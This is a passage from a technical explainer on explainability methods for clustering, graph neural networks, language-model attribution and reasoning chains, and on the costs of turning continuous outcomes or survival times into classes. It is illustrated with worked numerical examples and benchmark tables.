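The rewriting also works for k-means on a neural network's representations and for kernel k-means, which allows curved boundaries. The original paper left other kinds of clustering to future work. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) explains that covering the whole model takes one rewritten network per cluster. Like the classifiers, the rewriting takes the number of clusters as given, so it would explain the arbitrary split at age 45 just as readily.

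Other clustering algorithms have their own rules that an explanation can use. DBSCAN builds clusters from core points, which lie in crowded areas, and marks isolated points as noise. *ExDBSCAN* (2026) looks for small changes that would move a point into a given cluster. It counts a changed point as a member if the point lies within DBSCAN's neighbourhood distance of one of the cluster's core points. DBSCAN has no rule for new points, so this test is a natural extension of the algorithm.

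### Rules from Cluster-Explorer

Many analysts scale the data, compress them and only then cluster them, so an explanation of the last step would refer to features that nobody recognises. Ofek and Somech (2024), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, go back to the original table and look for short rules that describe each cluster. They measure a rule in three ways:

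- coverage, the share of the cluster's points that satisfy the rule
- separation error, the share of the points satisfying the rule that belong to other clusters
- conciseness, which is 1 divided by the number of conditions

One cluster that Cluster-Explorer explains contains 373 people from a census dataset. The rule "aged 16 to 48, education level 4 to 13, and not a husband" holds for 370 of them and for 20 people from other clusters. Its coverage is 370/373 = 99%, its separation error is 20/390 = 5% and its conciseness is 1/3. A shorter rule, "aged 16 to 35 and education level 4 to 13", has 95% coverage, 4% error and a conciseness of 1/2. Cluster-Explorer keeps both because neither is better on all three measures.

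To find such rules, the software lists the conditions that each row satisfies, including ranges of different widths and statements such as "not a husband". It then uses an algorithm from shopping-basket analysis to find combinations that most of a cluster's rows share, and discards those that also fit too many rows outside the cluster. By default it considers only the most promising columns, which it selects with small decision trees trained on the cluster labels. It uses classifiers only for this step. Considering every column raised the quality score by 0.01 and took about 14 times as long.

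Ofek and Somech tested it on 98 clustering results from 19 datasets and five clustering algorithms. The quality score is the average of coverage, conciseness and one minus the separation error.

| Method | Average quality score |
|---|---|
| Cluster-Explorer | 0.84 |
| SkopeRules (rules from a random forest) | 0.72 |
| Decision tree | 0.58 |
| Anchors (rules for single predictions) | 0.35 |
| SHAP | 0.32 |

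Every method in the comparison except Cluster-Explorer explains a classifier trained on the cluster labels. The comparison scores methods on exactly what Cluster-Explorer searches for. SHAP doesn't produce rules, so Ofek and Somech had to build them by joining the value ranges with the highest average SHAP values. They also used only points that the classifier had labelled correctly. SHAP's low score is therefore weak evidence of whether its attributions were accurate.

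The score can also rank a worse description higher. In the shop example, "at most 2 online visits and at least 2 store visits" fits the first group perfectly and scores (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83. "At least 2 store visits" wrongly includes the customer at (4, 2), but scores (1 + 0.75 + 1)/3 = 0.92 because it is shorter.

Even the perfect rule describes only the customers in the data. It would fail for a new customer with 3 online and 5 store visits, whom k-means would put in the first group.

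In a user study, 12 people with a background in computer science rated explanations from 1 to 7. Cluster-Explorer averaged 5.92, SkopeRules 3.71, the decision tree 3.42 and a typical member of the cluster 1.7. The order matches the quality scores, which suggests that people value what those scores measure. But the participants saw each rule's coverage and error along with the rule. They also only rated the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether the rules helped anyone use the clusters. The study did not include SHAP or Anchors.

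### Points that belong to no single group

A customer at (2, 2) is equally far from both centres. Evidential clustering can record this by spreading belief over sets of clusters. It might assign 0.1 to the first group, 0.1 to the second and 0.8 to "one of the two, but impossible to tell which". This differs from giving each group a probability of 0.5, which could also mean that good evidence supports even odds.

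*Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2025) extends threshold trees to such results. A leaf can be labelled "first or second group", and the user decides how tolerable each kind of mistake is. If a customer clearly belongs to the first group, assigning them to the second always gets a utility of 0, while assigning them to "first or second" gets a utility between 0 and 1.

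The reported explanation was satisfactory up to 93% of the time, but this figure depends on the utilities assigned to the answers. Suppose a tree assigns 75 of 100 customers correctly, gives a vague answer for 20 who clearly belong to one group, and is wrong about 5. It is 75% satisfactory if vague answers are worth 0, 85% if they are worth 0.5, and 95% if they are worth 1. If they are worth 1 and there are only two groups, a tree that always answered "first or second" would be 100% satisfactory even though it explained nothing.

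### Clustered time series

A substitute model is harder to avoid with time series. Fragkathoulas, Palpanas and colleagues (2026) point out in *GALACTIC* that many methods for clustering time series have no rule for assigning a new series to a cluster. With these methods, the only way to see how altering a series affects its cluster is to cluster everything again. GALACTIC therefore trains a classifier on the cluster labels and looks for the smallest change to a series that moves it to another cluster. It concentrates the changes on the stretches that matter most for the cluster, then selects a few changes that work for many series.

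On the UCR archive, GALACTIC altered fewer time points than competing methods. The classifier that substitutes for the clustering has to reproduce nearly all the original cluster assignments, but Fragkathoulas and colleagues don't claim that it is reliable for series unlike the data, which matters because every altered series is new. One could check a sample of the altered series by adding them to the data and clustering again.

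In *Explaining Clustering of Ecological Momentary Assessment Data Through Temporal and Feature Attention*, Ntekouli, Spanakis and colleagues (2024) explained three clusters of people's mood diaries. The diaries came from 187 students at Dutch universities, who answered up to eight questionnaires a day for 28 days. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each person's cluster and read off its attention weights, which show how strongly the network weighted each variable and moment. Some people had answered only half of the questionnaires, so the researchers padded the shorter diaries to equal length. If response rates differed between the clusters, the network could have recognised a cluster partly by this padding, which was not in the original diaries.

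Earlier work clustered time series and then trained a decision tree to predict the clusters from fixed facts such as demographics. A clinic can use such a tree to see who tends to be in each group, but not why they were put there, because the clustering never used those facts.

Other methods build the explanation into the clustering. *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data* (Schlegel, Tavares and Seidl, 2025) reviews several, including one based on shapelets, or short characteristic patterns. If the algorithm clusters series by how closely they match each shapelet, one can describe a group by the patterns its members contain or lack. Another approach arranges the clusters on a two-dimensional map with similar ones side by side, so doctors can follow an intensive care patient from one state to the next.

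### Judging an explanation without a correct grouping

An explanation can describe a clustering accurately even if the clustering is worthless, so the two need separate tests. Coverage, separation error and the classifier's accuracy all measure how well the explanation matches the clusters. Schlegel and colleagues call for better measures of faithfulness for unsupervised explanations, but these explanations can at least be compared with the clusters. The clusters themselves have no such reference. Ntekouli and colleagues had no true grouping of their participants to check their clusters against, and different clustering algorithms can produce quite different groups from the same diaries.

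Known labels don't always help either. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered messages from 20 online newsgroups and compared the clusters with the original newsgroups. Purity, the share of messages that came from their cluster's main newsgroup, was only 45%. But when they explained why two messages from different newsgroups were in the same cluster, the word "evidence" stood out in both, along with related words such as "court" and "warrant". The cluster was based on a shared subject that the newsgroup names didn't reflect.

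This is a good reason not to reject a clustering on purity alone, but it isn't strong evidence that the clustering was good. The paper shows only a few pairs of messages, and people can find a plausible link between many texts.

Analysts can also check whether the clusters are well separated. Ofek and Somech did this before their tests and discarded results in which points were hardly closer to their own cluster than to others. As a further control, analysts could run the whole procedure on artificial data generated from a single broad cloud with the same averages and correlations as the real data. If the classifier is just as accurate and the rules are just as tidy as on the real data, neither is evidence that the real data contain groups.

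## Graphs and generated text

A network that classifies graphs returns an ordinary class score, which needs no substitute, unlike a group number. The difficulty is in the input, because there is no neutral way to remove part of a graph. With generated text, it is easy to delete words from the prompt, but the output is harder to handle because it is a whole text instead of one number.

### How a graph neural network passes messages

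A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. A bank can treat accounts as nodes and payments as edges. A graph neural network (GNN) predicts something about a node, an edge or the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

Each layer of a GNN repeats three steps, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, set out as follows:

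1. Every pair of joined nodes exchanges messages, which the layer computes from the two nodes' current vectors.
2. Each node combines the messages it receives, for example by adding them.
3. Each node computes a new vector from the combined message and its old vector.

Ethanol without its hydrogen atoms is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen (C–C–O). If each carbon starts at 0 and the oxygen at 1, and each network layer adds the neighbours' values to a node's own, the values go from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1) after one layer and (1, 2, 2) after two. The first carbon's value now depends on the oxygen two bonds away. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025) explain in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* that, in general, a node's vector after L layers can depend on everything within L steps of it. To classify the whole molecule, the network pools the nodes' vectors,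 which here means adding the three values to get 5.

### Why deleting a bond isn't neutral

If we delete the bond between the second carbon and the oxygen, the total falls from 5 to 1, although the oxygen is still there. The input is also no longer a molecule but two separate pieces, each with an atom that has too few bonds. If the network was trained only on whole molecules, its output for this input is unreliable. Deleting a bond from a ring leaves the atoms connected but turns the ring into a chain, which is a different kind of molecule. Graphs have no equivalent of the grey patch used to hide part of an image, because the absence of a bond is itself information.

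Occlusion deletes each part of an input in turn and records how far the model's score falls. On graphs, a deletion can produce an input unlike any in the training data, as Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer showed in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (2020). They generated 2,000 random trees with either cycles or cliques attached (in a clique, every node is joined to every other) and trained a graph neural network to distinguish the two, with 99% test accuracy. For one graph with a clique, occlusion ranked an edge outside the clique highest. Deleting that edge cut the graph in two, and the network had been trained only on connected graphs.

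The table shows what share of the top-ranked edges belonged to the attached cycles or cliques.

| Method | Cycles | Cliques |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| CoGE | 0.78 | 0.99 |

CoGE, the paper's own method, compares the network's node vectors for the graph with those for similar real graphs, ten from the same class and ten from the other. Without deleting anything, it marks the nodes that make the graph resemble the first group and differ from the second.

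Other researchers keep deletion but try to make it less disruptive. GraphMask replaces a dropped edge with a learned baseline, as *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) describes. Newer counterfactual methods can add edges as well as delete them. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) points out that valid edits to molecules require knowing how many bonds each atom can form. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that counterfactual methods still need to become more general, efficient and reliable.

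### GNNExplainer: learning a mask over edges

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the same prediction. Trying every part would take too long, so it gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It minimises

−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + penalties

A is the table of edges, with 1 where two nodes are joined and 0 elsewhere. M is the learned mask, σ maps its values to the range 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. X holds the node features and y is the predicted class. One penalty favours small masks and another pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. GNNExplainer then drops the edges with low weights. It can learn a second mask over the node features in the same way.

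Suppose a molecule has ten bonds and the network predicts that it is toxic with probability 0.95. With only a certain group of three bonds as input, the predicted probability is 0.93. If the size penalty is 0.01 per bond, the total loss is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 for the full molecule and 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10 for the group, so GNNExplainer selects the group over the full molecule.

Learning a mask over a molecule's bonds still gives the network strange inputs. During learning, the network receives bonds with fractional strengths such as 0.4, and afterwards the explanation is based on a fragment of the molecule.

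Later tests have mostly contradicted the 2019 view of Ying and colleagues that gradient methods are unsuitable for graphs. Their worry was reasonable at the time. An edge is either present or absent, so a gradient may be large only over a very small range and therefore be misleading.

### When the planted answer is the wrong answer

Like the tests on artificial time series, most tests of graph explanations check whether an explanation finds a planted pattern. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that such tests can mark correct explanations as wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their three main objections.

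The network may use only one of two patterns. If each graph contains either a cycle or a "house" (a square with a triangle on top), the network can learn to detect houses and predict "cycle" whenever it finds none. No part of the cycle then caused the prediction. In *DT+GNN* (2022), which builds a GNN from decision trees so that people can read its rules, the trained model had learned to detect houses and treated cycles as "not houses". The same behavior could partly explain the low scores for cycles in the table above.

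The pattern may also contain more evidence than the network needs. If nothing else in the graph contains a triangle, the roof is enough to identify a house, but an explanation that highlights only the roof scores lower because it omits the walls.

The third objection is that a trivial rule may find the pattern without using the network. *GraphFramEx* compared explanation methods on node classification. On synthetic benchmarks, personalized PageRank performed best. It scores nodes by how easily a random walk from the target reaches them, so it would give the same answer for an untrained network. Gradient methods did better on tasks with more complex graph structure.

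An explanation method can score well on planted patterns even when it fails to show what the model relies on. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao et al. (2023) trained a GNN on biased data so that it could rely on the base graph instead of the attached pattern. PGExplainer, which trains one network to produce masks for all graphs, gave much the same explanations for this model as for the unbiased one. It still highlighted the pattern, so it would have scored well on a standard benchmark.

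The 2021 paper proposed three new synthetic datasets that avoid these problems. Fontanesi and colleagues instead search real molecules for substructures that separate the classes and that a GNN can detect. Their OpenGraphXAI collection has 15 datasets built this way. These patterns are more realistic than synthetic ones, but a network could still classify the molecules by some other difference.

### Comparative tests from 2022 to 2026

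Many explanation methods are designed for graphs, including SubgraphX, GraphLIME and CF-GNNExplainer, but only one of the 17 general toolkits counted earlier, GraphXAI, supported graphs. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) used GraphXAI to compare eight methods. SubgraphX did best on average on the paper's synthetic graphs, but no method did well on every measure.

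Explanations were also much less faithful when the true pattern was large. The average unfaithfulness score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, was 0.75 for large patterns, and the score was about 60% lower for triangles than for houses. Part of this difference may come from the test, which keeps only the top 25% of the nodes, edges or features. A pattern that takes up more than a quarter of the graph doesn't fit.

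*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) compared explanation methods on 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks with known answers, such as detecting a boron atom or counting rings. The best network had F1 scores from about 93% to almost 100%. If a molecule contains the pattern to be detected, the explanation should rank the pattern's atoms highest (a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). If a molecule contains no boron, all its atoms are equally relevant to the answer "no boron", so none should stand out.

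| Method | No atom stands out when none should | Finds the pattern | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Same score for every atom | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The last row wasn't in the study but follows from the scoring rules. An "explanation" that never distinguishes any atom would have had a higher average than every real method, so the average isn't a good basis for choosing a method. The separate columns are more useful. The gradient methods found the patterns fairly well but also highlighted atoms when there was nothing to find, while GNNExplainer and GraphMask were close to chance at finding the patterns.

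Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not use the intended chemistry. This is a serious doubt for the harder tasks, but a network that detects boron almost perfectly almost certainly uses the boron atom. They suspect that message passing is the cause. It spreads information about one atom to its neighbours, as in the ethanol example, and some methods highlighted atoms next to the pattern.

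In the largest recent test, *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) generated about two million explanations with eight methods, for classification and regression on nodes and edges. They tested each explanation without planted answers, by altering the inputs in the order it ranked them and comparing the result with random orders. Their score, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the explanation's order lowers the output further than a random order does.

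| Method | Node classes: features | Node classes: edges | Edge values: features | Edge values: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

Input × gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, matched or beat the methods designed for graphs. It typically took a few hundredths of a second or less, while GNNExplainer took about one to three seconds. Scores below 0.5 don't necessarily mean a method is worse than random, because the test counts ties as failures.

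Nerini and colleagues attribute the gap to the gradient methods' access to the network's internals, which they say GNNExplainer lacks. This is not quite right, because GNNExplainer learns its mask by gradient descent through the network. The test may also contribute to the gap. It deletes edges one at a time, so an explanation can score well by finding the edges whose removal most confuses the network, as when removing one edge cut Faber's graph in two. The comparison also left out SubgraphX and PGExplainer, partly because the researchers required open-source licences and explanations of both edges and features, so it doesn't show that simple gradients beat every graph method.

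The type of graph neural network (GNN) also affects how well explanation methods work. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) tested twelve methods on eight types of GNN. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) reports that some popular types proved much harder to explain in those tests than the simple type most studies use.

Even among graph tasks, the methods cover some better than others. *GnnXemplar* (2025) found no existing method of its kind for classifying nodes in large graphs. For comparison, it cut out each node's neighbourhood and treated it as a small graph with the node's label. This keeps every node that the GNN could have used, since the neighbourhood extends as many steps as the GNN has layers. But the label now belongs to the whole neighbourhood, so the converted task no longer identifies the node being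 classified.

### From a class score to a 200-word answer

A classifier that reads a 100-word film review returns one score for "positive", and explaining that score takes 100 attributions, one for each word. A language model that writes a 200-word answer produces perhaps 270 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own probability. Each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. With a 100-token prompt, explaining the whole answer takes 27,000 attributions to the prompt and 36,315 to earlier parts of the answer.

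*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes the choice of the next token as a classification over the model's vocabulary, to which any attribution method for classifiers applies. But few people want an explanation of a single token. Explaining the whole answer requires a number that represents it, and there are three common choices.

**The probability of one token.** This works when a single token carries the answer, such as "yes" or a year.

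**The log-probability of the whole answer.** The probability of an answer R is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum:

log p(R | prompt) = Σ log p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

One method has the model write a new answer to the altered prompt and measures how similar in meaning it is to the original. BERTScore, for example, does this by comparing the two texts' word representations.

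These measures can rank the same prompt words differently. Suppose the prompt is "Answer in French. The shop does not open on Sundays. Can I go there on Sunday?" and the model answers "Non, fermé" ("No, closed"), which we treat as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. Without "in French", the same tokens have probabilities 0.02 and 0.7, and the model would write "No, closed" instead. The second probability stays high because an answer that has started in French will probably continue in French. Without "not", the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, and the model would write "Oui, ouvert" ("Yes, open"). The table shows how far each measure falls, with invented but plausible values for similarity.

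| Number to explain | Without "in French" | Without "not" | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Non" | 0.88 | 0.60 | "in French" |
| Probability of "fermé" after "Non" | 0.10 | 0.60 | "not" |
| Log-probability of the answer | 3.94 | 2.48 | "in French" |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.05 | 0.70 | "not" |

All four rows are correct. The log-probability explains why the model wrote these exact words, while similarity explains why it gave this message, which is what someone checking the shop's opening hours wants to know.

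The difference grows with the length of the answer. If deleting a request for a formal tone lowers the log-probability of each of 270 tokens by 0.02, the total falls by 5.4. If deleting the opening hours affects only the word "nine" and lowers its log-probability by 3, the request for a formal tone looks more important than the opening hours. Measuring similarity instead avoids this problem, but the model has to write a new answer for every altered prompt, and the result depends on how the similarity measure was built. Computing the log-probability takes only one pass over an existing answer.

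### ContextCite and multi-level explanations

*ContextCite* (2024) traces a model's answer back to the documents supplied with the question. It explains the probability of the original answer, or of one statement in it. The method works like LIME, with the documents' sentences as the features. Its tests include deleting the top-ranked sentences and measuring how far the answer's log-probability falls. Because this test and the explanation both rely on the answer's probability, the test can't show whether explaining a different measure would have suited the user better.

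*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduces MExGen, which adapts LIME and SHAP to generated text and lets the user choose which numerical score of the output to explain. It scores large units first and then refines the important ones. For a context of 20 sentences with 15 words each, it might score the 20 sentences and then the 15 words of the highest-scoring sentence, instead of all 300 words. However, a decisive word gets no attribution of its own if its sentence scores just too low to be refined.

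The MExGen tests address the weakness of scoring an explanation with the same measure used to compute it. For news summaries and question answering, the researchers computed explanations from different measures, deleted the top-ranked tokens, and tracked BERTScore, log-probability and BARTScore (which uses another language model's probabilities). This shows whether an explanation built for one measure also scores well on the others. But all these tests delete tokens, and the model may react to broken sentences as a GNN does to broken molecules.

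Two newer methods deal with missing words differently. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines a prompt token's score as

A = log [ p(answer | full prompt) / p(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ]

*DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces the selected tokens with the marker that normally ends a text. This treats the tokens as unknown rather than deleted, which matches SHAP's original definition of a missing feature. The method keeps the answer fixed and splits the change in the answer's score into positive and negative shares that add up exactly to the total change. For long prompts, users can sum the shares by sentence or passage, and these sums still add up to the total. However, the end marker is still a chosen baseline, and a prompt full of end markers is hardly neutral.

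### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before the final answer, which raises the same problem as the example of the sedative and the blood pressure. Suppose a prompt gives a ticket price of 40 euros and asks what 3 tickets cost. The model writes "3 × 40 = 120" and then answers "120". An attribution for the answer might give 90% of the credit to the 120 in the reasoning and 10% directly to the 40 in the prompt. This attribution is correct, but a user who wants to know which facts mattered learns little from it.

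Credit can be traced back another step. If half of the score for the 120 in the reasoning comes from the 3 and half from the 40, then the 40 gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55 of the total and the 3 gets 0.45. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) takes this approach for models that read both images and text. It estimates how much each token contributes to each later token, and combines direct effects with those that pass through the reasoning. According to *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026), the FlashTrace method also traces credit from the output through the reasoning to the input.

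This is easier than in the hospital example because the same model writes and reads the intermediate steps, so every link can be measured. But an error in one link affects everything behind it, and a long chain of reasoning has thousands of links.

The prompt's influence also changes during the reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared the average attribution of the prompt with that of all earlier text, for four models and three datasets. The prompt's share generally fell at first, then rose to a peak between 50% and 80% of the way through. The paper suggests that the models return to the question to check an answer they have just found, but it leaves confirming this to future work. An explanation of only the final token would miss this pattern.

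### Can the model explain itself?

Asking the model for its reasons would be much simpler. In the shop example, it might write, "I said no because the shop does not open on Sundays." This matches the attribution based on meaning but leaves out "in French", which had the larger effect on the exact words.

A reason that a model writes after its answer is more generated text. It can't have influenced the answer, and nothing forces the model to base it on what did. The reason may well be right, since the model can reread the prompt and work out what a sensible reader would have used. But this makes it least reliable when the model used something a sensible reader wouldn't, which is when an explanation is most useful.

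Reasoning written before the answer has a stronger claim to explain it, because the reasoning is part of the model's input when it generates the rest. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* cites a 2025 study with causal evidence that selected tokens in the reasoning store intermediate results and pass them on. Other tokens may contribute nothing. The prompt can also affect the answer directly, bypassing the reasoning, as in the 10% that went straight from the 40 to the answer. If a misleading hint in the prompt acts this way, the written steps may not mention it.

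Written reasons also don't measure how much each factor contributed. A reader given the reason "mainly because of the price" can't tell whether the price accounts for 55% or 95% of the result, or check whether the contributions add up.

A fair comparison between attributions and the reasons that models write themselves has to present both in the same form, since people find sentences easier to use than lists of numbers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore puts the attributions into words. It uses MExGen to find the sentences and words that influenced short answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Because the models are small by current standards and the answers are short, the results don't establish how the two kinds of explanation compare for long answers from reasoning models.

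For now, a model's stated reason for an answer is best treated as a testable hypothesis. If the reason includes a sentence from the prompt, one can delete or change that sentence and check whether the answer changes. It is just as important to change things that aren't in the stated reasons, because testing only those reasons can't reveal one that is missing.

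## What is lost when a number or a waiting time is turned into classes

Turning another problem into classification lets most explanation methods run without adjustment, but the explanation may no longer fit the original question. For example, an estate agent can replace house prices with "above or below 400,000 euros", and a hospital can replace survival times with "dead or alive after five years".

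### Three places where a conversion can do harm

Suppose a model values a house at 520,000 euros and the agent wants to know why.

The agent could convert the prices into classes before training. Houses that sold for 410,000 and 900,000 would then have the same label, so a classifier trained on the labels cannot learn the difference in their prices.

The agent could also keep the price model for valuing houses and train a separate classifier just to explain it. The valuations would stay the same, but the explanation would describe the classifier, which may rely on different features from the price model. Classifiers trained on cluster numbers to explain a clustering have the same weakness.

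The agent could instead explain the price model itself, in euros, and tell the seller only which features raised the price. This is coarser, but it explains the right model, and the agent can still give the amounts if the seller asks.

The loss is hardest to undo when prices are converted to classes before training, because the agent has to go back to the original prices and train again. With a separate classifier, the agent can at least check how often the two models' predictions match, although the models may arrive at the same prediction in different ways.

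### The data-processing inequality

A theorem from information theory limits what any conversion can achieve. Let X be the features, Y the number to predict and C a class computed from Y. Then

I(X; C) ≤ I(X; Y)

Mutual information, I, measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Processing Y can't add to the information it contains about X.

Suppose a price is equally likely to be 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 or 400,000, and the features determine it exactly. The features then provide 2 bits about the price but only 1 bit about whether it is above 250,000, so converting the price to these two classes loses half the information. If the features instead determine only whether the price is in the upper or lower half, and chance decides the rest, they provide 1 bit in both cases and the conversion loses none of it.

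The inequality therefore rules out a gain in information but doesn't determine how large the loss will be. It also describes what a perfect learner could extract, and real models often extract far less.

In *Constructing Variables Using Classifiers as an Aid to Regression*, Troisemaine and Lemaire (2024) trained 32 classifiers, each to predict whether a number lies below a different threshold, then gave the classifiers' probabilities to an ordinary regression model as extra features. On a dataset of road altitudes, the error of a linear regression fell from 0.99 to 0.09, even though the classifiers compute these probabilities from the existing features and a perfect learner would gain nothing from them.

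Across 33 datasets, the extra features mainly helped linear regression, single decision trees and a naive Bayes model. Random forests and XGBoost gained little because they can already represent complicated relationships. The extra features make explanations harder to read, since an attribution may go to "probability that the altitude is below 30 metres" instead of to a location.

### The cost of splitting at the median

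According to Letzgus and colleagues, people have usually explained regression models either by applying classification methods unchanged or by turning the problem into classification. The simplest way to form classes is to split the values at the median, and the resulting loss is easy to derive for normally distributed quantities.

Let X be a feature and Y the number to predict, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation r. If they are jointly normal, X equals rY plus noise that is independent of Y. Let B be +1 when Y is above its median and −1 when it is below. The noise has no correlation with B, and Y × B is just the absolute value of Y, so

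corr(X, B) = r × (average of |Y|) = r × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 r

A correlation of 0.50 therefore shrinks to 0.40, and the explained variance, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 25% to 16%.

For a cut anywhere else, Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, gives the factor

e = h / √(p(1 − p))

where h is the height of the normal curve at the cut and p is the share of cases on one side. The further the cut is from the middle, the greater the loss:

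| Distance of cut from the mean | Factor | Correlation of 0.50 becomes | Explained variance of 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.76 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 7% |

Cohen also expressed the loss in terms of sample size. With 80 people and a true correlation of 0.30, a standard test detects the relationship 78% of the time. After a split at the mean, it does so only 57% of the time, the same as with 50 people and the original numbers. The split is therefore equivalent to discarding 38% of the sample, and a cut one standard deviation from the mean is equivalent to discarding about 55%. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, equate a median split with discarding a third of the data.

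These figures apply to normal distributions. Cohen estimates that the factors may be up to 15% higher in real data. A split can raise the correlation if the relationship is a step function, but he considers such cases uncommon, at least in the behavioural and social sciences.

The figures also say more about small samples than about large ones. Suppose prices scatter around their expected value μ(x) with the same standard deviation σ for every house. The probability that a price exceeds a cut c is then

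P(Y > c) = Φ((μ(x) − c) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. This probability rises steadily with the expected price, so a classifier that has learned it well ranks houses exactly as a price model would. What it lacks is the scale in euros. And if σ differs between houses, one house can have a higher probability than another merely because its price is more predictable.

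Letzgus and colleagues show how losing the scale distorts explanations. In their auction example, the seller refuses any price below 1,000. They list three functions of the price P that all cross 1,000 at the same point, and so all fit the same yes-or-no decision. At a price of 1,100 they give very different amounts above the threshold:

| Function | Value at P = 1,100 | Amount above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
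| P | 1,100 | 100 |
| P² / 1,000 | 1,210 | 210 |
| tanh(P − 1,000) + 1,000 | 1,001 | 1 |

Only the first amount is the seller's actual gain. A classifier trained on "sold or not sold" could have a score shaped like any of the three, and its attributions would add up to the corresponding amount.

### Moving the cut-off

The cut-off can also change which feature looks important. Suppose parcels take 1 to 5 days depending on distance, with each number of days equally common. Customs officers stop 1 parcel in 20, whatever the distance, and this adds 10 days. A model that uses both the distance and whether customs stopped the parcel predicts every delivery time perfectly.

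The table shows the two features' shares of the variance in the number of days. For the yes-or-no questions, it shows how much each feature alone improves accuracy over always giving the more common answer.

| Question | Distance | Customs |
|---|---|---|
| How many days? | 30% of the variance | 70% of the variance |
| More than 3 days? | +40 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| More than 7 days? | 0 | +5 percentage points |

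A company that promises delivery within 3 days needs to consider distance, while one that refunds customers after 7 days needs to consider only customs. Each explanation is correct for its cut-off, but neither explains the delivery time itself. Without a practical reason for a particular cut-off, the ranking of the features partly reflects the analyst's arbitrary choice.

Altman and Royston say researchers should never try several cut-offs and keep the most convincing one, because this exaggerates the difference between the groups and often produces spurious findings. The same warning applies to picking the cut-off that gives the tidiest explanation.

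### Survival times and people who leave early

Turning a survival time into "died within five years" also discards detail. A patient who dies after a month gets the same label as one who dies after four years and eleven months, and the explanation becomes one set of attributions instead of a curve over time. Nobody knows the correct label for patients who leave the study early.

Suppose a study follows 100 equally ill patients, 50 at hospital A and 50 at hospital B. In each hospital, 10 die in the first two years and 10 more in the next three, so the true five-year risk is 40%. Hospital B stops reporting after two years, so the study records 30 deaths, 30 survivors and 40 patients with no label.

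| Treatment of the 40 patients | Deaths | Patients counted | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Count them as survivors | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Drop all of hospital B, including its 10 deaths | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Count each patient followed beyond year two twice | 40 | 100 | 40% |

Dropping the 40 patients removes only people who were still alive, and counting them as survivors hides the 10 later deaths at hospital B. Weighting works because each patient still observed after year two also represents one who is no longer observed. A survival model gets the same answer by multiplying the survival rates for the two periods: 80% survive the first and 75% of those survive the second, so 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% survive both.

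The errors can also make an irrelevant feature look important. Suppose the hospital is one of the columns. If the analyst drops the 40 patients, every remaining patient from hospital B has died, so a classifier would learn a 100% risk of death there, against 40% at hospital A. If the analyst counts the 40 as survivors, the risk at hospital B appears to be 20%, which makes the hospital look protective. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would rank the hospital near the top in both cases, although the hospital makes no difference to survival.

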